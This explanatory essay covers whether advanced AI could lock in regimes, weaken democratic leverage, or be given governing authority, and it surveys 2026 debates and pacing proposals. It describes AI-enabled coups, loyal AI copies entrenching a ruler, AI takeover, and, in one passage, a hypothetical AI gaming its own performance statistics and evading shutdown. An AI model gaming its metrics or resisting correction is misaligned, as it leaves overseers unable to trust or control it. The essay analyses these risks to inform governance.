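Tyrannies usually end. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether AI could make a tyranny last. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can do any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Lock-in means that particular rulers, rules or values become very hard to change.

| What has ended or changed past regimes | How AGI could protect a regime |
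|---|---|
| Invasion or influence from abroad | It couldn't by itself, unless the regime dominated its rivals |
| The ruler's ageing and death | AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals |
| New technologies and ideas | The regime could restrict research and debate |
| Rebellion | Loyal AI systems could watch and outnumber opponents |

Aging may be one of the weaker of these protections. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged.

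A successor can reinterpret a dead ruler's wishes, but a regime with AGI could store those wishes in an AI system and make many exact copies of it. If officials later disagreed about what the ruler wanted, they could consult a fresh copy. If the answers from copies in use began to change, the regime could reset those copies or go with the majority answer from a large number of them. A very cautious regime could avoid unfamiliar questions by stopping technological and social change.

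A regime wouldn't need to do all this at once. It could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to work out how to last for centuries.

Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a society on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating. They are less sure that AI systems would keep exactly the goals their designers intended. They argue that long-term stability would be feasible but say little about how likely it is. They also note that people might want to lock in good things, such as basic rights or a requirement to make decisions democratically.

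They think rival groups could solve a commitment problem by building AI systems to enforce a compromise between them. In the democratisation model, an elite could use the same method to guarantee payments to the poor without giving them the vote. In the earlier example, a guaranteed income of 14.5 a year would be enough to prevent a revolution and would cost the elite less than democracy. The citizens would be fairly comfortable but unable to dismiss a government that made a terrible mistake.

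### Would votes still count?

Goldstein and Salib think that writers on gradual disempowerment pay too little attention to how a democracy would respond. If AI took most people's jobs, a majority of voters, rather than a small, poor minority, would demand redistribution to avoid starving, and politicians would have to meet that demand. With the redistributed money, people would remain the economy's main customers, so companies would continue to make what people wanted even if AI did nearly all the work.

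Goldstein and Salib don't think concentrated ownership would necessarily be a problem either. If a single private company owned all the AI labour, its owners would have very few votes, so a politician could win office by promising to tax the company heavily or take it over and share the proceeds. In selectorate theory, the size of the winning coalition depends on the rules for choosing a leader, and those rules don't require voters to have jobs. Voters also wouldn't need to understand economic policy to notice that life was getting worse and vote the government out.

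Past democracies give this argument mixed support. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues conclude that democracy doesn't uniformly reduce after-tax inequality, because it can change both redistribution and the structure of the economy, with opposing effects. Mass unemployment would create much stronger pressure than most of those democracies faced, so their record may understate what voters would demand.

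Raising the money would also be difficult. Dorrell reports that taxes on employment supplied just over 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in the United Kingdom. If jobs disappeared, governments would have to tax capital instead, and owners can often move capital abroad. Dorrell cites research at the International Monetary Fund estimating that a 15 per cent tax on capital income in the UK would cost households more than twice as much income as it raised. A much richer society might accept that loss, but a government would still need time to build a new tax system.

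The argument's weakest assumption is that voters could still remove their rulers through elections. Rulers who lose an election leave office only because officials, judges, soldiers and the public would resist if they stayed. These are among the people AI might replace. Elections can continue even when voters cannot remove their ruler, as in Russia.

Rose Hadshar, one of the three writers on AI-enabled coups, described a less obvious decline in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. In her scenario, the United States keeps its elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete to offer the most generous state benefits. Voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and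 influence what people believe about questions such as whether AI systems deserve rights.

This scenario is hypothetical, and parts of it would be hard to hide from rival companies, courts and journalists. But it shows that redistribution can happen without democratic control. Even if Goldstein and Salib are right that voters would get their money, those voters could still have no say over war, surveillance or the next AI system.

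Personal AI agents might help citizens notice when rulers govern badly. Hall hopes that everyone will have an AI delegate to follow politics for them, but warns that companies own the agents. A company could change how millions of delegates described a bill to regulate it, and each user would see only a plausible summary. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* argues that loyal delegates would be useful, but that people would also need something like a state that aimed to empower them. Even if a delegate tells its user that the government has broken the law, a court still has to be able to stop the government.

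### Owners, taxpayers and oil

The comparison with oil states comes from the economic idea of the rentier state, a government that lives mainly on income that requires little productive work from its people. Goldstein and Salib argue that Kulveit and colleagues misapply it. The idea draws on the work of the economist Hazem Beblawi, who required that the income come from abroad and that only a small part of the population help produce it. In the typical Gulf monarchy, the state owns the oil and hardly needs to tax anyone.

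Goldstein and Salib argue that a government that taxed privately owned AI would depend on the citizens who owned it, because they could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike. If the government redistributed enough, ordinary people could buy a share of the AI too, and the government would then depend on a large part of the population. They cite Norway, whose government remains responsive. The country has great oil wealth but needs voters' consent and private companies' help to use it.

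The distinction is sound, but it protects only people who own something. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people as owners of capital, but acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital. A government that raises 100 billion a year from AI has to worry about 50 million households if each supplies 2,000, but only about ten boards of directors if ten companies each supply 10 billion. Broad ownership would make government more responsive, but Goldstein and Salib expect redistribution to create that ownership, and a government has to be responsive before it will redistribute, so elections would have to start the process.

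Their two replies about owners are also in tension. If owners can shut down production, they can put strong pressure on voters who want to tax them. If the government can easily take over a company, the owners' power to strike does little to protect against a bad government, and the state could end up owning the AI itself.

Some oil-producing countries have already moved from private to state ownership. American companies developed Saudi Arabia's oil, and the Saudi government took full ownership of their joint company by 1980. Carvalho expects governments to draw leading AI companies into the security state, partly because AI has obvious military uses. It could then become unclear whether those companies were private or state-owned, even if no government formally nationalised them.

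Political scientists disagree about how much harm oil does to democracy. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and several other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on natural resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured profits that had gone to foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, ownership matters a great deal, as Goldstein and Salib say.

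Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found its large oil fields in 1969. Its record suggests that strong institutions can survive sudden wealth, but not that wealth would create them. Rulers without such institutions may still share some of their wealth when they are afraid. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia's king announced about 130 billion dollars of extra spending on things like housing and public sector pay, but didn't offer an elected parliament. His response closely fits the democratisation model.

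Oil is an imperfect guide to AI because AI could constrain rulers more than oil does in some ways and less in others. An AI company can move some of its work to another country, which an oil field can't, and this limits how far a government can exploit the company. But every oil monarchy still needs human soldiers, police and officials. A state with fully automated forces would be independent of its people in a way that no oil monarchy has been.

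### Is labour already losing its share?

If AI were making workers less necessary, their share of national income might fall. That share has fallen in many countries, but the decline began long before modern AI. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman found a drop of about five percentage points worldwide since the early 1980s. They attributed roughly half of it to cheaper investment goods, especially information technology, which encouraged companies to replace labour with capital. In the United States, employees' pay and benefits fell from about 58 per cent of national income (before depreciation) in 1970 to a little over half by the early 2020s.

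These figures are a poor measure of political leverage. They include the salaries of chief executives, and economists disagree about how much of the decline comes from automation, trade, the market power of large companies or the way statisticians count the self-employed. The vote has not always depended on a high labour share either. On Allen's estimates, labour's share of British income fell during the early nineteenth century, yet Parliament extended the franchise in 1832. A government can still need millions of workers when their share of national income is half instead of 58 per cent, so a fall of that size is a much smaller change than no longer needing workers at all.

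Goldstein and Salib doubt that human work will become worthless. Suppose an hour of scarce computing power could either earn 1,000 dollars designing drugs or do an hour of bookkeeping. A company would do better to pay a person several hundred dollars for the bookkeeping and use the computer to design drugs, even if the computer were better at both. Wages could therefore rise as AI became more valuable. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this would no longer hold if computing power became so plentiful that there was no better use for it, or if AI and people competed for something both need, such as energy or land. Nobody yet knows which case will apply.

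### Does lock-in need one dominant power?

Goldstein and Salib object that Finnveden and colleagues assume the hardest part of their lock-in argument, which is that a single "dominant institution" has uncontested economic and military power. No institution in history has had such power, and Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for one to gain it in a world of liberal democracies. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights all exist partly to stop one group from gaining permanent control, and it is unclear why the other groups would agree to give up these protections.

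They are right that such a body would need an explanation, and an agreement to create it seems unlikely. But Davidson and colleagues describe how someone could gain dominance without an agreement. If one country's AI advanced much faster than everyone else's, a coup in that country could give its leaders power over the rest of the world, and the separation of powers would help only if it survived the coup.

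Lock-in within one country may not require world domination either. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without dominating even its own region. Nuclear weapons, a powerful ally and the destruction a war would cause have been enough to discourage invasion. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a more general possibility, that several rulers could each keep power indefinitely if defence became permanently easier than attack. This is speculative, since new weapons have repeatedly changed the balance between the two. But if it happened, preventing any single power from dominating the world would not be enough to prevent lock-in.

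MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping advanced AI available to many groups within each country. Spreading the hardware would make it harder for one government to dominate the others, but it would do much less for citizens whose own government no longer needed them. Those citizens would have to rely on their own access to advanced AI, and on courts, legislatures and armed forces that a ruler couldn't replace with obedient machines.

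## Can governing, or the reform of government, be left to advanced AI?

Building courts and legislatures that could withstand a ruler with obedient machines would take years, so people may want to leave the work to AI. A country could postpone reform until AI can help design it, with people still making the final decision, or it could give AI the authority to decide. It could do either without the other. A parliament could wait ten years for a brilliant system to draft an electoral law and then vote the draft down, or it could let an ordinary system decide asylum claims next month. A country that postpones reform may act too late, and one that delegates decisions may be unable to take them back.

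### When reform can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse set out the argument for postponement before criticising it. On this view, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will either be aligned (pursue the goals people intend) or not. If it isn't, it will take over, and better political institutions won't help. If it is, people can ask it to solve their other problems. Alignment would therefore be the only problem worth working on now.

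They accept this argument for some kinds of work. If AI will soon find new drugs far faster than chemists can, years of searching without it help only the patients who need treatment before the AI arrives. But many problems can't wait.

Some problems will arrive before AI is good enough to solve them. A group could seize a country with the help of only moderately capable AI. It would then control whatever more powerful AI came later, so nobody else could use a superintelligence to restore the balance of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have some power than to overthrow everybody.

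Other problems may not arrive until later, but the best chance to deal with them is early. For example, the norms governments are now setting for autonomous weapons could influence how many drones countries build later. Early choices can last a long time. The last major treaty on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Some solutions are also slow for reasons that better AI wouldn't remove. Suppose a reform needs *D* years of drafting, followed by several years of consultation, votes and staff training. If AI will arrive in *T* years and make drafting *k* times as fast, waiting for it gets the reform finished sooner only if

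$$T < D\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

If drafting a reform takes two years and AI would make it ten times faster, waiting for AI saves time only if it arrives in less than 1.8 years. If AI arrives in five years and the later stages still take six, the reform takes 11.2 years instead of eight. Waiting might produce a better law, but a government that starts now can also use AI for any work that remains when it arrives.

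Elections cause a similar delay. An American president who takes office in January 2029 will normally serve until January 2033, so voters could choose who would be in charge during an intelligence explosion before they know one is coming.

Finally, rivals may find it easier to agree before they know who will win. Suppose the leader in a race for superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of controlling everything, and its rival has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose also that the value of a share rises with its square root, so that the first part matters most:

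| | Value to the leader | Value to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Race for everything | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Agree to split 80 to 20 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| The leader has already won | 1.00 | 0 |

Both sides have a reason to agree to the split while they don't know who will win, but once the leader has won, it would lose by sharing. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that it would be very hard for the leader to make a credible promise to share.

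These tests have different results for different reforms. The table applies the tests to a legal limit on how many military AI systems one person can command and to simpler rules for unemployment benefit.

| Test | Limit on military command | Simpler benefit rules |
|---|---|---|
| Does the problem come before AI can solve it? | Yes, if AI makes coups easier first | Yes, but it remains fixable |
| Will the chance to act disappear? | Yes, once somebody controls the systems | No, a legislature can act in any year |
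| Do early choices set precedents? | Yes, in the first contracts and designs | Hardly |
| Does the solution take years? | Yes | Partly, because of votes and training |
| Is agreement easier before the winners are known? | Yes | No, most people know how they would be affected |

The limit on military command meets every test, so it can't safely wait. The case for acting now on benefit rules is much weaker, and AI might soon make them far easier to rewrite. But the tests are mainly about permanently losing the chance to act, and give little weight to harm during the wait. If simpler rules would prevent 100,000 late payments a year, waiting five years means 500,000 late payments, even if AI then drafts excellent rules in an afternoon. American states could have used the same reasoning to put off workmen's compensation, since they could have passed it in any year.

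A government that waits for AI to help it also needs to prepare to use it. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the most powerful publicly available models. A government that hasn't changed its purchasing and privacy rules may be unable to use the AI it was waiting for. Somebody also has to decide whether an AI adviser will help a politician pursue selfish aims, and whether anyone outside a few companies and governments can use it.

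### The long reflection and viatopia

Some philosophers would postpone the much larger question of what kind of future humanity should aim for. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill thought it would be worth spending many centuries on this.

His more recent idea, viatopia, is an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards an excellent future, and it doesn't require describing that future now. It would include material abundance, a low risk of catastrophe, good collective decisions and many open options. Formally, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome.

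Goldstein and Salib worry that both ideas could be illiberal in practice. Suppose a small group with good morals could seize power and end democracy. The group would have a 20 per cent chance of creating a society worth 50 per cent of the best possible one, and failure would be worth nothing. Keeping markets and democracy would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent of the best possible one.

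| Strategy | Chance of success | Value if it succeeds | Expected value | Can it reach viatopia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seize power | 20% | 50% | 10% | Yes |
| Keep markets and democracy | 100% | 45% | 45% | No |

Anyone who cared only about reaching viatopia would support the coup, although its expected value is less than a quarter as high as the alternative's. Goldstein and Salib are unsure which strategy MacAskill's view recommends. MacAskill could reply that viatopia is a goal rather than a rule for choosing between gambles. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that many of his practical proposals are liberal, including measures against AI-enabled coups. The example shows the danger of pursuing a threshold no matter what else is lost, but MacAskill doesn't have to do that.

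Their objection to the long reflection is about economic growth. An economy that grows by 3 per cent a year becomes about 370 times as large in 200 years. If people wanted to spend those 200 years preparing for radical change, somebody would have to hold growth back, perhaps by banning AI development and space settlement. If growth can continue, it is unclear what the proposal adds, because liberal societies have debated and revised their values for centuries.

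That is a good argument against stopping change in general. A narrower rule could protect some of the most important choices while giving up much less. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or unless there is widespread approval. This would hardly affect today's economy. But somebody would have to enforce it for as long as the reflection lasted, and few written constitutions have survived for 200 years.

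AI could also do the reflecting, perhaps completing the equivalent of millions of years of human thought in an hour. If most people rejected its conclusions, a government could force them to obey, which would give the AI authority over them, or it could let the AI argue its case in public like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib regard only public argument as liberal, but doubt that it would have much effect if the conclusions were very strange.

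### The case for giving AI authority

Democracies already let experts make some binding decisions. Politicians have an incentive to stimulate the economy before an election and leave the resulting inflation for later, so many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates. If AI could set them better, the same reasoning would support letting AI set them.

The argument for letting AI govern is strongest when lives are at stake. If an AI system could allocate a health budget in a way that prevented 10,000 more deaths a year than ministers could, keeping the ministers in charge would mean 10,000 more deaths each year. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group of human guardians could have the knowledge and virtue to rule everyone else. A superintelligence might at least have the knowledge, so opponents of AI rule would need a reason other than lack of knowledge to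 reject it.

In *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, Rost (2026) looks for those reasons and argues that theories of government have always assumed that the people who govern and the people they govern have comparable minds. Voters may know less than a central banker, but they or their representatives can follow an explanation and recognise a failure.

Rost tests this on a fairly modest proposal. A single superintelligent system has authority over one defined area, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions keep control of everything else. They can overrule or dissolve the system, and they must renew its authority regularly. The system also tries to do the job it was given. The paper then applies six requirements:

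| Requirement | What it demands | Rost's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can judge the reasons for its decisions | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Somebody can make it explain itself and penalise failure | Unsolved, depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Unsolved, depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its power | Fails, and needs new political theory |
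| Subsidiarity | It does only what lower levels of government can't | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Government still works if it breaks down | Fails, but better design might help |

The legitimacy problem arises because expertise doesn't by itself confer authority. The philosopher David Estlund called the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know better than a patient whether an operation is necessary, but that doesn't entitle her to order it. Similarly, a government needs a right to command as well as knowledge. The philosopher John Rawls influentially argued that this right depends on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

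In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will reoffend, as long as they received warnings about its limitations. The developer kept its method secret. A legislature could ban that kind of secrecy, and better research tools may reveal more of how AI models work. Rost is more concerned that nobody could follow a superintelligence's reasoning even with full access to it.

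This may be too pessimistic, because people can often check an argument they couldn't have found themselves, as students do with mathematical proofs. But an argument for a health budget is harder to check than a proof, because it depends on uncertain forecasts and disputed values, while mathematicians agree on what makes a proof valid.

Citizens might instead judge AI by its results. That would work for traffic lights, because a city can compare journey times and accidents within weeks and go back to the old system if they get worse. It would be much harder for pensions policy, whose effects take decades and depend on many other events. A powerful system could also influence the statistics people used to judge it. If its task were to shorten hospital waiting lists, it might remove patients from the lists without treating them.

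The objection about contestability comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, just as a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Parliament might have a legal right to switch off a superintelligent system, but that right would be worth little if members couldn't tell when to use it or the system could stop them from using it.

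Legislators can read a central bank's published reasoning, question its governor and eventually replace her. Suppose each of the three checks misses a serious failure one time in five. If they work independently, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. Rost points out that all such checks on a superintelligence would depend on overseers who couldn't judge its work. If the checks always missed the same failures, all three would miss a serious failure 20 per cent of the time.

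A limited mandate may also grow. A legislature that sees the system succeed in one area has good reason to give it another, and a crisis creates pressure to let it exceed its mandate. Many problems also span several areas. Even if every transfer were lawful and sensible, people would gradually stop practising the work of government. They could still vote to take that work back, but they would be bad at it, because after twenty years there might be no ministers or officials who had ever put together a budget.

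Limits on a higher authority can be hard to enforce even between human institutions. In 2012, twelve national parliaments formally objected to a European Commission proposal on the right to take collective action, such as strikes. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among the member states' governments, not because it accepted the parliaments' objections.

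Rost considers the objection that the result is circular, since the requirements come largely from democratic theory and a system that nobody can understand is bound to fail some of them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same requirements. Central banks, for example, do well on accountability. This shows that the requirements aren't impossible to meet, but the failure on legitimacy still follows almost directly from how the hypothetical system is defined. Someone who thinks good results are enough to justify a government could reject the legitimacy requirement, but would still have to explain how people could tell that the results were good.

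The argument is weaker against less powerful AI and against several systems that check one another. Rost suggests that any workable proposal would probably need several systems and would have to be limited to areas where people can judge the outcome. AI could then run traffic lights, but not decide how much the young should pay towards old people's pensions.

All of this assumes that the AI is trying to do its job. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July. But METR reached this view mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". An AI capable enough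 to govern a country would not have those limits, so evidence that today's models are safe does little to show whether it could be trusted with power.

### The argument among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued publicly about human control. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed sources familiar with internal discussions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has often advocated human control, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

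Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. In an interview on 18 November, he called giving AI control a "terrible idea" that could happen by accident or design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Elon Musk repeated his view that people will become "like pet Labradors" to superintelligence, but he also supports technology to connect human brains to computers.

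Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should often do particular tasks by itself, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that he accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any different. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that complaint, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’ to AI*.

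Apart from Musk, who was making a prediction, these executives all say that people should remain in charge. They are competitors, and Anthropic had first sold shares to the public a week before, so each had a commercial reason to seem trustworthy. The more useful disagreement is about which decisions count as governing. A car that brakes for a child is carrying out a task, but deciding how much to slow traffic to save one more life is a political choice, even if an engineer makes it by adjusting the software.

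Some of Amodei's earlier remarks show how difficult it is to draw the line. In February he said that people would really want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described, as a possibility rather than a plan, an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Deciding who gets what is one of the main things governments do, so that economy would put AI on the governing side of his own distinction.

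On 30 October, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (October 2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. His rule clearly covers prison sentences and military strikes, but it is less specific about how much a human overseer has to do. An official who approves a thousand AI recommendations a day may be overseeing them in name only. The Pope added that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, but that the world lacks institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

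### Attempts to buy time

If institutions aren't ready for superintelligence, another option is to slow its arrival. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one.

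Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability $p_i$ to the word that actually came next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

$$\text{Perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its AI. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and if it improves to one in ten, its perplexity falls to ten. Real models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.

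Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity, though an excellent research tool, has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model after its first stage of training, on large amounts of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to teach the model to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. A company that had reached the limit could put more computing power into this second stage. The limit would then change how companies built powerful AI without necessarily making it less powerful.

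*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary with the same title as the OpenAI essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because under the proposal a company that couldn't demonstrate adequate safeguards would have to stop. But if each company judges its own safeguards, it can make the limit as loose as it likes.

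The proposal therefore assumes that rivals can trust each other's figures or that outsiders can check them. Checking is difficult even when a company cooperates, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment of the company's research speed-up. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several independent organisations access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. They would monitor figures such as the share of Anthropic's AI research that AI performs. A company can withdraw such access unless the law requires it.

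Amodei's principles for legislation, listed in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. These rules would not depend on companies' goodwill, but they would work only if a legislature could pass them in time and regulators could tell when a company had broken them.

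The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would require much more of the American government. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

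Congress could impose a ban without companies agreeing among themselves, but it would have to define a technology that doesn't yet exist, and a new department would have to detect violations and resist pressure to make exceptions. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. That might be easier to define, but violations would happen inside companies' computer systems, so inspectors would need at least as much access as evaluators have now. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that rules slowing AI development would probably need international agreement, because they could otherwise give an advantage to countries that ignored them.

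They also suggest bringing the start of an intelligence explosion forward. If developers made some improvements in AI methods earlier, fewer would be left to make all at once, so the fastest period of change might be slower. Governments would also have longer to use good AI advice before the greatest dangers arrived. But an earlier start would leave less time for the reforms that can't wait, such as limits on who can command military AI.

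A less drastic idea of theirs is to agree now on what would count as the start of an intelligence explosion, for instance AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. A legislature could decide in advance what should happen at that point, such as compulsory inspections. Legislators who doubt that the point will ever come would give up little by voting for this, because the measures would take effect only if they were wrong.
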